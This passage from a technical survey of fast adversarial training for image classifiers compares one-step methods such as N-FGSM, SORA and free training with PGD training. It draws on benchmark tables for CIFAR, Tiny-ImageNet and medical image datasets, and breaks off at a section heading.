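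The robustness is real, at least in a small case. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks and used an exact verifier to prove that, at radius 0.1, 96.8% of test images were robust after random-start training and 96.7% after PGD training. Gradient masking can't produce this result, because the verifier doesn't search by following gradients.

One-step training with a random start still fails at larger perturbation radii. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start raised the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%. At 16/255, early stopping kept accuracy at 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training.

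The limit also varies with the network. At radius 8/255, Teymourian and colleagues measured 42.48% accuracy under AutoAttack for random-start training of a PreActResNet-18, a common variant of ResNet-18. A wider network, WideResNet-28, ended at 0.00%.

De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues argue in *Make Some Noise* (2022) that clipping is part of the problem. Clipping keeps the total perturbation within the radius, which doesn't leave room for both strong noise and a strong attack. Suppose the radius is 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and a colour value starts at 100. Noise of +12 takes it to 112, and a gradient step of +8 takes it to 120. Clipping then returns it to 108, the same value it would have reached without the gradient step.

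Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as data augmentation, meaning a random alteration of the training image, and attacks the noisy image:

$$x_{\text{aug}} = x + \eta, \qquad x_{\text{train}} = x_{\text{aug}} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_{\text{aug}}, y)\big)$$

Each coordinate of η is uniform between −k and k. The defaults are k = 2ε and a step size of α = ε. The method does not clip the result to the radius, so with these defaults a colour value can change by as much as 3ε. Like plain FGSM, it takes two passes per batch.

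De Jorge and colleagues tested both changes. At radius 8/255, clipping lowered robust accuracy, and the drop was larger with stronger noise. Without clipping, training at larger radii needed stronger noise to avoid collapse. N-FGSM matched or beat gradient alignment, a much slower fix, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of photographed house numbers.

This success is a problem for the view that a random start helps by making the change shorter. If the noise and the gradient signs are independent, the mean squared change per coordinate in N-FGSM is

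$$\frac{k^2}{3} + \alpha^2 = \frac{4\varepsilon^2}{3} + \varepsilon^2 = \frac{7\varepsilon^2}{3}$$

The typical change in N-FGSM training is therefore about 1.5 times as long as a full FGSM step, compared with about 0.9 times in random-start training, so reliable one-step training can't require a short change. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss around images stayed smooth after N-FGSM training, and they suggest that strong noise has the same effect as an explicit penalty on curvature. Teymourian and colleagues instead credit the greater variety of changes. The two explanations are compatible, and neither paper has an experiment that distinguishes between them.

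### Reusing earlier perturbations

FGSM-PGI (prior-guided initialisation) starts the attack from information gathered in earlier training iterations, as Pan and Yao explain in *FastAT Benchmark* (2026). The weights change little from one update to the next, so a perturbation that recently raised the loss on an image probably still does. A single gradient step from there resembles a late step of a longer attack, without the computation of the earlier steps. The method also penalises the distance between the network's predictions at the starting point and at the final attacked image.

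The drawback is higher memory use. On CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao measured a peak of 2.54 GB for FGSM-PGI and 1.39 GB for plain FGSM. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes, the peaks were 18.57 GB and 4.56 GB, respectively.

### Penalties on curvature and abnormal examples

A different approach leaves the attack alone and trains the network to keep its loss nearly linear, so that one step remains a good attack. GradAlign, the method of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds their gradient-alignment measure to the training loss:

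$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here δ is the change made by the one-step attack, η is random noise within the radius, and λ is usually 0.2.

This repair directly counters the breakdown of local linearity, and it prevented collapse at radii where a random start failed. But the penalty contains a gradient with respect to the image, which training has to differentiate again with respect to the weights. These second derivatives roughly triple the compute needed for FGSM training.

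ELLE (efficient local linearity enforcement) avoids second derivatives by comparing loss values. It picks two random points x_a and x_b in the allowed region and a third point between them, x_c = (1 − t)x_a + t x_b, where t is a random number between 0 and 1. The penalty is

$$\lambda\Big(L(x_c) - (1-t)\,L(x_a) - t\,L(x_b)\Big)^2$$

For a linear loss, the loss at x_c is the weighted average of the losses at the other two points, so the penalty is zero. The curved loss d − 5d² is 0 at d = 0 and d = 0.2 but 0.05 at their midpoint, which gives a squared gap of 0.0025. With the common setting λ = 1,000, the penalty is 2.5. Teymourian and colleagues report that, with such large multipliers, the penalty often overflowed on WideResNets and ruined the run.

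AAER (abnormal adversarial examples regularisation) waits for a symptom of failure. An attacked image is abnormal if the gradient step *lowered* its loss, as FGSM does on the curved loss above at radius 0.3. If n of the m images in a batch are abnormal, the penalty is

$$\lambda_1\,\frac{n}{m}\Big[\lambda_2 D + \lambda_3 \max(S_{\text{abnormal}} - S_{\text{normal}},\, 0)\Big]$$

D is the average fall in loss on the abnormal images. The two S terms are the average squared change that the attack step causes in the network's outputs, one for abnormal images and one for normal images. In a healthy batch, n is close to zero, so the penalty is too. AAER needs no extra passes, because training already computes the outputs before and after the step. Most comparisons use N-AAER, which combines this penalty with the noise of N-FGSM.

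NuAT penalises the difference between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. It arranges the differences for a whole batch in a matrix and adds up the matrix's singular values, a quantity known as the nuclear norm.

According to Pan and Yao, LIET removes label information during training. This targets the shortcut suspected of causing label leaking and, in the accidental-trigger account, collapse.

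### Adapting the step to the curvature

SORA (second-order adaptive method), by Teymourian and colleagues, tolerates curvature and shortens the step when there is too much of it. Let g be the gradient before a trial step of size α, let p be its signs, and let g′ be the gradient after the step. The slope of the loss along p is ‖g‖₁ before the step and pᵀg′ after it. If the loss is quadratic and this slope is falling, it reaches zero, and the loss reaches its peak, at a step of

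$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - p^{\top}g'/\|g\|_1}$$

For the loss d − 5d², the slope is 1 at the clean input and 0.5 after a step of 0.05. The formula gives 0.05/(1 − 0.5) = 0.1, exactly where the loss peaks. If the slope doesn't fall, the loss keeps rising and the method uses the longest step allowed.

An exact version would need an additional gradient for every batch. SORA saves this by using the measurement from one batch to set the step for the next:

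1. Add random noise between −ε and ε to each colour value, and compute the gradient.
2. Draw a separate step for each colour value, uniformly between 0 and α*, and move the value in the direction of its slope. Clip only to the valid pixel range.
3. Update the weights on this image, extending backpropagation to the input to obtain g′.
4. Update a running average v of the slope ratio pᵀg′/‖g‖₁, giving the new measurement a weight of 0.05.
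5. For the next batch, set α* to 0.02/(1 − v), but never above 2ε.

The formula uses the constant 0.02 in place of the trial step, so α* is a rule of thumb rather than the peak's exact location. α* is about 5/255 at v = 0 and about 10/255 at v = 0.5. At radius 8/255, it is capped at 16/255 when v is above about 0.68.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step for almost the whole run. It then amounts to random noise plus a gradient step of random size, without clipping to the radius, which is very close to N-FGSM. The results agree with this. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for a PreActResNet-18 at radius 8/255, with each method's recommended settings:

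| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 42.48% | 0.00% | 1.03% |
| GradAlign | 42.49% | 20.67% | 0.77% |
| ELLE | 40.63% | 19.70% | 34.60% |
| N-FGSM | 43.95% | 21.75% | 1.90% |
| SORA | 43.83% | 21.56% | 35.54% |
| PGD-2 | 42.30% | 20.72% | 40.84% |
| PGD-10 | 46.15% | 22.88% | 50.70% |

SORA and N-FGSM are practically tied on the two CIFAR datasets. On the tissue images of PathMNIST, SORA kept readjusting its step and retained most of its robustness, while N-FGSM lost nearly all of its own.

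Halving N-FGSM's step size to 4/255 raised its PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08%, but lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. For GradAlign, Teymourian and colleagues tried five penalty strengths on PathMNIST, and none gave more than 8.65% accuracy. They argue that a method isn't fast if it needs a new search for settings on every dataset, since the search can take more compute than multi-step training.

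Their claim that SORA always matches or beats other fast methods is too strong. On Tiny-ImageNet with a WideResNet, SORA scored 14.31% under AutoAttack against 16.58% for N-FGSM, though SORA had higher clean accuracy. PGD-2, which takes three passes per batch instead of two, beat SORA by five points on PathMNIST. That dataset was not entirely new to SORA, because they had run limited tuning experiments on it. They did no tuning on TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images, where N-FGSM was slightly ahead on a PreActResNet-18, with 48.15% against 47.06%.

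### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's program resets the weights to their running average at the end of any epoch in which held-out PGD-10 accuracy is more than 8 points below its best. It waits at least three epochs between resets and allows at most five in total. The rule adds no passes if the program already measures PGD-10 accuracy to choose the best checkpoint.

A reset helps only if the average is still robust. In plain FGSM training the average drifts too, and the rule ended at 38.34% under AutoAttack, about what plain FGSM reaches with ordinary averaging. Pan therefore combined the rule with a training loss that keeps the outputs on clean and attacked images close together:

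$$\mathrm{CE}(z_c, y) + \frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z_c - Z_a\|_* + m\,\|z_c - z_a\|_2^2$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, and z_c and z_a are the outputs for a clean image and its attacked version. Z_c and Z_a collect these outputs for a batch of B images. The middle term is the nuclear norm from NuAT, and the last compares each image with its own attacked version. The clean images require a third forward pass, so a run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about two hours for PGD training.

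Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5% under AutoAttack, while the other two averaged 50.67%. With the reset rule, all four runs finished between 50.19% and 50.61%. However, a reset can explain the improvement in only one of the two runs that had collapsed. In the other, the rule never triggered, so it never changed the weights. The extra measurements may have changed that run's random numbers and therefore its outcome.

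The controls on the one genuine rescue are convincing. Raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, and the run ended at 7.94%. Resetting at a fixed epoch just before the collapse gave 49.99% without any detection. So resetting works if it comes in time, but a delay of one epoch can be too long.

Pulling the weights gently towards the average throughout training was less reliable. One of five such runs collapsed, and a stronger pull ruined training. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

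On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the rule never triggered in the main runs, so those results are due to the training loss. That loss needs tuning for each dataset. The nuclear-norm weight of 4.0 that worked on CIFAR-10 gave 11.2% on CIFAR-100, while a weight of 1.25 with a stronger image-by-image term gave 27.15%.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Most papers on these repairs use their own networks and schedules, which makes their scores hard to compare. Pan and Yao therefore reimplemented over twenty methods in one codebase, released in April 2026. They use each method to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, at radius 8/255, for 100 epochs, with no additional data. The optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size and label smoothing are also the same for every method. For each run, they keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out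 images and test it with AutoAttack.

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent, over three random seeds, and the training time on CIFAR-10. The Tiny-ImageNet figure for N-AAER comes from Pan, who reused the benchmark's released results.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Time | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 7,027 s | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 |
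| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 6,954 s | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 17.04 ± 0.08 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 2,937 s | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 2,605 s | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 2,647 s | 26.29 ± 0.16 | 19.55 ± 0.11 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 5,612 s | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 1,941 s | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 |
| N-AAER | 47.38 ± 0.18 | 1,864 s | 22.74 ± 1.17 | 8.74 ± 11.65 |
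| Random start | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 1,902 s | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 1,996 s | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 2,943 s | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 |

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but whether they do depends on which PGD result is used for comparison. The paper states that weight averaging was applied to every method, yet it lists PGD training both with and without averaging, and the two results differ by six points on CIFAR-10. If the one-step methods all use averaging, as the stated protocol implies, the fair comparison is with the averaged PGD result of 50.49%, which none of the one-step methods in the benchmark reaches.

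The best of them come close to PGD training, though. LIET is half a point behind on CIFAR-10 and takes 37% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet it is 0.11 points ahead, but with three seeds that lead is too small to mean much. Under the same protocol, Pan's training loss with the reset rule scored 50.45% on CIFAR-10, equal to averaged PGD training, and was slightly ahead of it on CIFAR-100 (27.15%) and Tiny-ImageNet (20.47%). But Pan tuned that loss for each dataset and reports the tuning runs by their AutoAttack accuracy, so tuning could explain part of its 0.25-point lead on CIFAR-100.

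Robust accuracy also doesn't show how much clean accuracy a method loses. On CIFAR-100, LIET's clean accuracy was 50.47%, compared with 57.62% for averaged PGD training. FGSM-PGI reached 56.61%, and its robust accuracy was only a third of a point below LIET's. Pan and Yao, who helped develop LIET, note that it compares better with averaged PGD training against PGD than against AutoAttack.

Plain FGSM may have collapsed during training despite its 37.28% score, since checkpoint selection picks the best moment of the run and weight averaging makes that moment last longer. Teymourian and colleagues report 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack for plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 with all four of their convolutional networks. The benchmark figure is a fair estimate of the result of training with FGSM and keeping the best checkpoint, but the method remains unstable.

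The standard deviations matter as much as the means. If two of the three ELLE runs on CIFAR-10 scored the same, those two reached about 47% and the third about 3%, so the mean of 32.46% is not close to any of them. Random-start training also varied widely, whereas LIET, FGSM-PGI and averaged PGD training stayed within a fraction of a point on all three datasets. Three successful runs are still weak evidence that a method is safe, since one that collapses half the time would succeed in all three one time in eight.

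Some low scores may be due more to the settings than to the method. NuAT is the best one-step method in the table on CIFAR-10 and the worst on CIFAR-100. When Teymourian and colleagues used a weaker penalty for datasets with many classes, NuAT had the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the one-step methods they tested on CIFAR-100 with a PreActResNet-18, but it still did badly on Tiny-ImageNet.

GradAlign's training time is harder to justify. On CIFAR-10 it took almost three times as long as N-FGSM for a gain of 0.22 points, which is within the variation between seeds. On Tiny-ImageNet it took 35,944 seconds, longer than the 28,573 seconds of averaged PGD training, and produced a less robust model than N-FGSM, which took 8,163 seconds.

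### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends on the compute budget, the radius, the data and the consequences of a failed run. Averaging the weights and keeping the checkpoint with the best held-out PGD-10 accuracy are worthwhile with any method, since both add little compute.

1. **Check whether multi-step training is affordable.** In the benchmark, averaged PGD training took about 3.6 times as long as N-FGSM and was the most robust method on CIFAR-10. For a single final model, the extra time is often cheaper than investigating failed runs.
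2. **At small radii, use a random start or N-FGSM.** On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues reached 43.43% robust accuracy at radius 2/255 and 30.18% at 4/255 with random-start training, in about 12 hours on four graphics cards. The safe range depends on the data, so 4/255 is not a universal limit.
3. **At 8/255 on ordinary photographs, start with N-FGSM.** It takes no more passes than plain FGSM and did not collapse in the CIFAR tests above. With a third more time, LIET adds about two points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. FGSM-PGI is the better choice if clean accuracy matters and there is enough memory.
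4. **Above 8/255, rule out the plain random start.** N-FGSM and GradAlign have the best evidence at these radii, and N-FGSM is much cheaper. Compare it with a short PGD run before relying on it, because the benchmark tested no radius above 8/255.
5. **On an unfamiliar kind of data, try SORA and PGD-2 side by side.** The PathMNIST results show that a good record on CIFAR-10 doesn't carry over. If PGD-2 is clearly better, the third pass is worth paying for.
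6. **Include failed runs in the price.** If a run costs c and collapses with probability p, and nobody notices until the end, each successful model costs c/(1 − p) on average. Pan's method without resets takes 1.05 hours and collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs, so a success costs about 2.1 hours, slightly more than PGD training. If a failed run is unacceptable, use multi-step training, or a method whose averaged weights stay robust together with the reset rule.

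## Choosing the number of steps, the step size and the radius for training

One-step and ten-step training are two points on a scale of attack strength, which also depends on the step size α and the radius ε. Many tiny steps can stop short of the edge of the allowed region, and a few long steps can skip over points of high loss inside it.

### Whether the steps can cross the region

A colour value can move by at most kα in k steps of size α. To reach a given edge of the allowed region, it must move ε from the clean image, or up to 2ε from a random start. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 at radius 8/255, which cover up to 14/255. From the clean image, a value can reach the edge on the fourth step, which leaves three steps to make up for any in the wrong direction. From a random start at −8/255, seven steps in the same direction end at +6/255, which is 2/255 short of the far edge.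 This is the largest possible shortfall, and only one random start in eight is too far from a given edge to reach it.

At radius 16/255, the same seven steps could not reach the edge even from the clean image. Anyone who doubles the radius should therefore use longer steps or more of them.

Single-step training works only in a narrow range of step sizes. Wong and colleagues varied the step from 1/255 to 16/255 in random-start training at radius 8/255. Robust accuracy rose until the step reached 10/255, but training collapsed above 11/255. Early stopping recovered some robustness at 16/255 (40.38%), but less than the 10/255 step gave without it.

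### What additional steps buy

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) compares step counts on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 at radius 8/255. The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack combined with another strong attack, MultiTargeted. Training for the last column also used 500,000 unlabelled images.

| Steps | Total distance kα | Passes per batch | Clean | Robust | Robust, extra data |
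|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25ε | 2 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 1.25ε | 3 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 1.25ε | 5 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 1.8ε | 9 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 2.2ε | 11 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 3.6ε | 17 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 58.87% |

Adding a second step makes by far the largest difference. The one-step network's low clean accuracy is similar to that of the runs Wong and colleagues stopped just before a collapse, so its result may come from an early checkpoint. Going from two steps to ten adds about three points, or four and a half with the extra data, while going from ten to sixteen adds only half a point and requires six more passes per batch.

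The total distance also grows after four steps, so finer steps may not explain all of the later gain. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, come closer to separating the effect of finer steps from that of total distance. They trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet at radius 16/255 with 5 steps of 4/255, 10 of 2/255 or 20 of 1/255, each covering 20/255 in total. Accuracy under PGD with 2,000 steps was 35.9%, 36.8% and 38.2% respectively, so using four times as many steps to cover the same distance gained 2.3 points. Their attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder for the attacker than causing any error, so these figures are not comparable with most other ImageNet results.

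The gain was much larger when each batch also contained the unchanged images:

| Steps in training | Attacked images only: PGD-10 | PGD-2000 | With clean images: PGD-10 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.0% | 35.9% | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 36.8% | 56.6% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 54.1% | 38.2% | 55.9% | 13.6% |
| 30 | 52.5% | 39.2% | 56.2% | 20.9% |

The network trained on mixed batches with ten steps does best under PGD-10 but has almost no robustness to PGD-2000. Xie and Yuille traced the problem to batch normalisation, which estimates one set of statistics for the whole batch even though clean and attacked images have different ones. With separate statistics for clean and attacked images, mixed training with five steps kept 31.2% accuracy under PGD-2000 instead of 0.0%. The number of attack steps needed in training can therefore depend on a part of the training recipe that seems unrelated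 to the attack.

The gain from adding steps also depends on the data. *TAET* (2025) reports a much larger gain on long-tailed data, where some classes have far fewer training images than others. Going from five steps to ten raised AutoAttack accuracy from 19.77% to 31.17%, but it lowered clean accuracy from 78.86% to 74.25% and lengthened each epoch from 54 to 85 seconds. With thirty steps, an epoch took 208 seconds. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) also found the best balance between clean and robust accuracy at ten steps.

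Additional steps may not help at small radii. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) compares one-step and seven-step training under attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change. The one-step networks were more accurate at small test radii and the seven-step networks at larger ones. Ten steps is a reasonable default at 8/255, but a short comparison on the actual data is worth running.

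### Training at a larger radius than the test

Training with a larger radius requires no extra passes through the network. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training*, ten-step training at 9.6/255 reached 51.81% robust accuracy at the test radius of 8/255, one percentage point more than training at 8/255. This gain was twice that from increasing the number of steps to sixteen. With extra data, the gain from the larger radius shrank to about a third of a point.

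It was also unreliable with TRADES, a training loss that combines the loss on clean images with a penalty for changes in the output probabilities under attack. A radius of 9.6/255 raised TRADES from 51.91% to 52.50% without extra data but lowered it from 59.45% to 58.64% with extra data.

Much larger radii can ruin training. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with ten-step PGD at a range of radii. Robust accuracy fell sharply once the training radius passed about 15/255 on CIFAR-10, or about 8/255 on photographed house numbers.

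Increasing the radius gradually from a small value can help when training would otherwise fail, as Liu and colleagues found, but it makes little difference at ordinary radii. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) raised the radius gradually to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. Accuracy under AutoAttack was between 48.17% and 48.48%, compared with 48.51% with a constant radius.

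The radius can also differ from image to image. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) starts with one radius for all images and then adapts it to each. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, including the shared phase raised accuracy under PGD-1000 from 13.71% to 24.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.48% to 68.80%.

### The case for a weaker training attack

Training against a weak attack can make a network much more robust, but training against a stronger one usually works better. Wong and colleagues wrote, after their success with one-step training, "Defenders don't need strong adversaries during training." They argued that a rough approximation of the inner maximum is enough, though they still recommended strong attacks for testing. On MNIST at radius 0.3, their one-step network kept 88.77% accuracy under PGD, compared with 89.90% for the PGD-trained network. On CIFAR-10, however,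 PGD-7 training was more than four points ahead once it had the same speed-ups.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the strongest attack can harm training. PGD keeps raising the loss after the network misclassifies an image, and may push the image far into another class's region. The network must then fit clean images of one class and attacked images of another that lie in almost the same place. In a small two-class network, they found that 20-step PGD heavily mixed the two classes in a late layer. Stopping the attack at the first misclassification caused much less mixing.

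Their method, friendly adversarial training, looks for the *least* harmful change that still fools the network by a margin ρ:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\min_{y'}L(\theta,x+\delta,y')\ge\rho$$

If no allowed change fools the network, the method maximises the loss as usual. In practice, the program runs PGD until the network misclassifies the image, then takes τ more steps and stops. With τ = 1, an image that the network gets wrong after step 3 receives four steps instead of ten. Setting τ to the full step count gives ordinary PGD.

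Stopping the attack early has a theoretical justification. Robust accuracy counts a misclassified adversarial example as one error, however high its loss. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove a tighter upper bound on the rate of adversarial errors than one based on the maximum loss. But a tighter bound on the errors of a given network does not guarantee that training to minimize it produces a more robust network. The bound also assumes a perfect search, which PGD cannot provide.

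Friendly training's stopping rule adjusts the step count without a schedule. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) records the step at which networks first fail under a 20-step attack at radius 0.1. An ordinarily trained network usually failed after the first step. A network trained at radius 0.1 failed at widely varying steps, and one trained at 0.2 classified many images correctly throughout all twenty. Friendly training therefore uses few steps while the network is weak and more as it improves. Zhang and colleagues saw the average count rise during training and jump when they lowered the learning rate.

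### Curricula and the cost under stronger tests

*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) also increases the attack's strength, but for all images together. Training starts with few PGD steps and adds more whenever the network becomes accurate against the current attack. According to the paper, starting with the full attack makes the network overfit to it. A related method, dynamic adversarial training, sets a target for c, the convergence measure described earlier. This measure is closer to zero for a stronger attack.

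Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-32-10, taking the results for the other methods from earlier work. C&W in the last column means PGD with a loss based on the gap between class scores instead of cross-entropy.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
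| Friendly, radius 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, radius 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

The curriculum loses ten points of clean accuracy and does worse under C&W, so there is little reason to use it here. Friendly training appears to improve on the PGD baseline without a tradeoff, but that baseline is the original 2017 result, and later PGD training with improved schedules did considerably better.

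Pang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by changing only the stopping rule in a ResNet-18 training recipe. They tried three schedules for raising τ during training. Clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to between 85.67% and 86.56%, and accuracy under PGD-10 fell by less than a point. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell further, from 48.51% to between 45.96% and 46.60%. Friendly training therefore trades robustness for clean accuracy, and most of the lost robustness doesn't show up in a PGD-10 test. Using fewer steps makes a similar trade. In the step-count table above, training with four steps instead of ten raises clean accuracy by 3.1 points and lowers robust accuracy by 2.9 points. Pang and colleagues did not test friendly training at the larger radius, where Zhang and colleagues had their best robust results.

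A curriculum can also save compute. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) uses an improved one-step method for 70 epochs, switches to PGD shortly before the learning rate drops, and stops training at epoch 78. If the one-step phase takes two passes per batch and the PGD phase uses ten steps, the run needs about a quarter as many passes as 78 epochs of PGD training. This works only if the one-step phase doesn't collapse before the switch.

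### A step size for each image

In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) keep to one step but vary its size. They sorted CIFAR-10 images by the average length of the loss gradient during training. When they provoked a collapse with a step of 14/255, the loss became distorted first around the tenth of images with the largest gradients. Training only on large-gradient images also collapsed at smaller step sizes than training only on small-gradient images.

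Their method, ATAS, therefore gives image i the step size

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\gamma}{c+\sqrt{v_i}}$$

where v_i is a running average of its squared gradient length. Here c is a constant that limits the step, unrelated to the convergence measure above. With their CIFAR settings, the step approaches 16/255 for a tiny gradient, is 8/255 for a gradient of length 0.01 and shrinks to 4/255 for one of length 0.03. The attack starts from the change saved for the same image in the previous epoch. It needs no additional passes, but the program has to store a change for every training image.

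On a WideResNet-28-10, ATAS kept 48.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.84% for the same method with a fixed step size and 0.00% for random-start training. PGD-10 training reached 51.27% but took 8.49 hours, compared with 1.63 for ATAS. On a ResNet-18, ATAS came within 0.6 points of PGD-10 training. Choosing the step size well recovers much of the accuracy that additional steps provide, though less of it on the larger network.

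### Free adversarial training

Ordinary PGD training discards some useful work. Each backward pass during the attack could also supply a gradient for the weights, and the pass for the weight update could supply one for the image. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use both gradients from every pass:

1. Run the current batch, with its current change δ, forward and backward through the network.
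2. Update the weights with one gradient and move δ by a full step of ε with the other, clipping it to the radius.
3. Repeat on the same batch m times, then keep δ as the starting point for the next batch.

To keep the total number of updates constant, they divide the number of epochs by m. The attack always lags slightly, because the weights change between its steps. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, a WideResNet-32-10 gave these results:

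| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

Free training with eight repeats of each minibatch matched PGD-7 training in about a seventh of the time. On CIFAR-100 it did better, with 25.88% accuracy under a PGD-20 attack compared with 22.76% for PGD-7 training. With more than eight repeats, clean and robust accuracy fell on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

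In free training, δ starts at zero and moves in full steps of size ε, so each of its coordinates is always −ε, 0 or ε. Wong and colleagues had attributed the failure of earlier one-step methods to examples restricted to those three values, but free training works with the same restriction.

Free training's speed advantage mostly disappears with faster schedules. When Wong and colleagues applied the same speed-ups to all methods, free training took as long as PGD-7 training to reach 45% robust accuracy, and nearly three times as long as random-start training. It needed 80 epochs' worth of passes because it benefits less from a fast learning-rate schedule. In the ResNet-18 comparison by Huang and colleagues, free training took 0.33 hours and had 36.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, while ATAS took 0.30 hours and had 45.38%. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses free training to produce all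 its robust models, but the later one-step methods are a better choice for a new project.

### Attacks that change only a few pixels

All these results concern attacks that can change every pixel slightly. A sparse attack can change only a few pixels, but by any amount within the valid range. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks against sparse attacks and tested them with a sparse counterpart of AutoAttack that could change up to 20 pixels. Robust accuracy was 36.2% after training with a 20-step attack and 0.0% after training with a one-step attack.

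The attack involves choosing which pixels to change as well as how to change them. A 32 × 32 image has more than 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20 pixels, and one gradient doesn't reliably identify the best set. The allowed region is also not convex. The average of two allowed changes may alter 40 pixels, so an attack can't move in a straight line from one set to another.

Kim and colleagues found that collapsed FGSM networks can fail when the attack's change is scaled down. Zhong and colleagues checked whether their one-step-trained network had the same weakness. It classified 77.5% of clean images correctly and 90.4% of images under the one-step attack. Scaling down the change lowered accuracy to 69.1% at worst, while the strong sparse attack lowered it to 0.0%. The one-step attack was choosing the wrong pixels, and changing the step size would not fix that. Random starts did not prevent the collapse,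 and gradient alignment and adaptive step sizes were ineffective or insufficient. Training with up to 120 changed pixels cut clean accuracy to 32.5%, and robust accuracy was still 0.0%.

A sparse attack also makes the outer problem harder. A small change in the weights can make a completely different set of pixels the worst one, and the training gradient may then jump. For two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂ with worst-case changes δ₁ and δ₂, Zhong and colleagues bound the difference between the training gradients by

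$$A\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + B\,\|\delta_1-\delta_2\| + C$$

where A, B and C depend on how smooth the network is. The middle term can stay large even when the weights are almost equal. Two allowed changes to a CIFAR-10 image can be at most about 3.5 apart in Euclidean distance at the usual radius of 8/255, but about 11 apart when each alters 20 pixels. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that the jumps occur, but clean accuracy did fluctuate sharply throughout their one-step runs.

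Their remedy smooths the training loss by combining soft labels, which spread some of the target probability over other classes, with a TRADES-style loss. The TRADES-style loss alone raised one-step training from 0.0% to 31.0%, compared with 61.7% for 20-step training with the same loss. The full method eliminated the collapse and narrowed the gap to multi-step training.

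## How weak attacks make defences look robust

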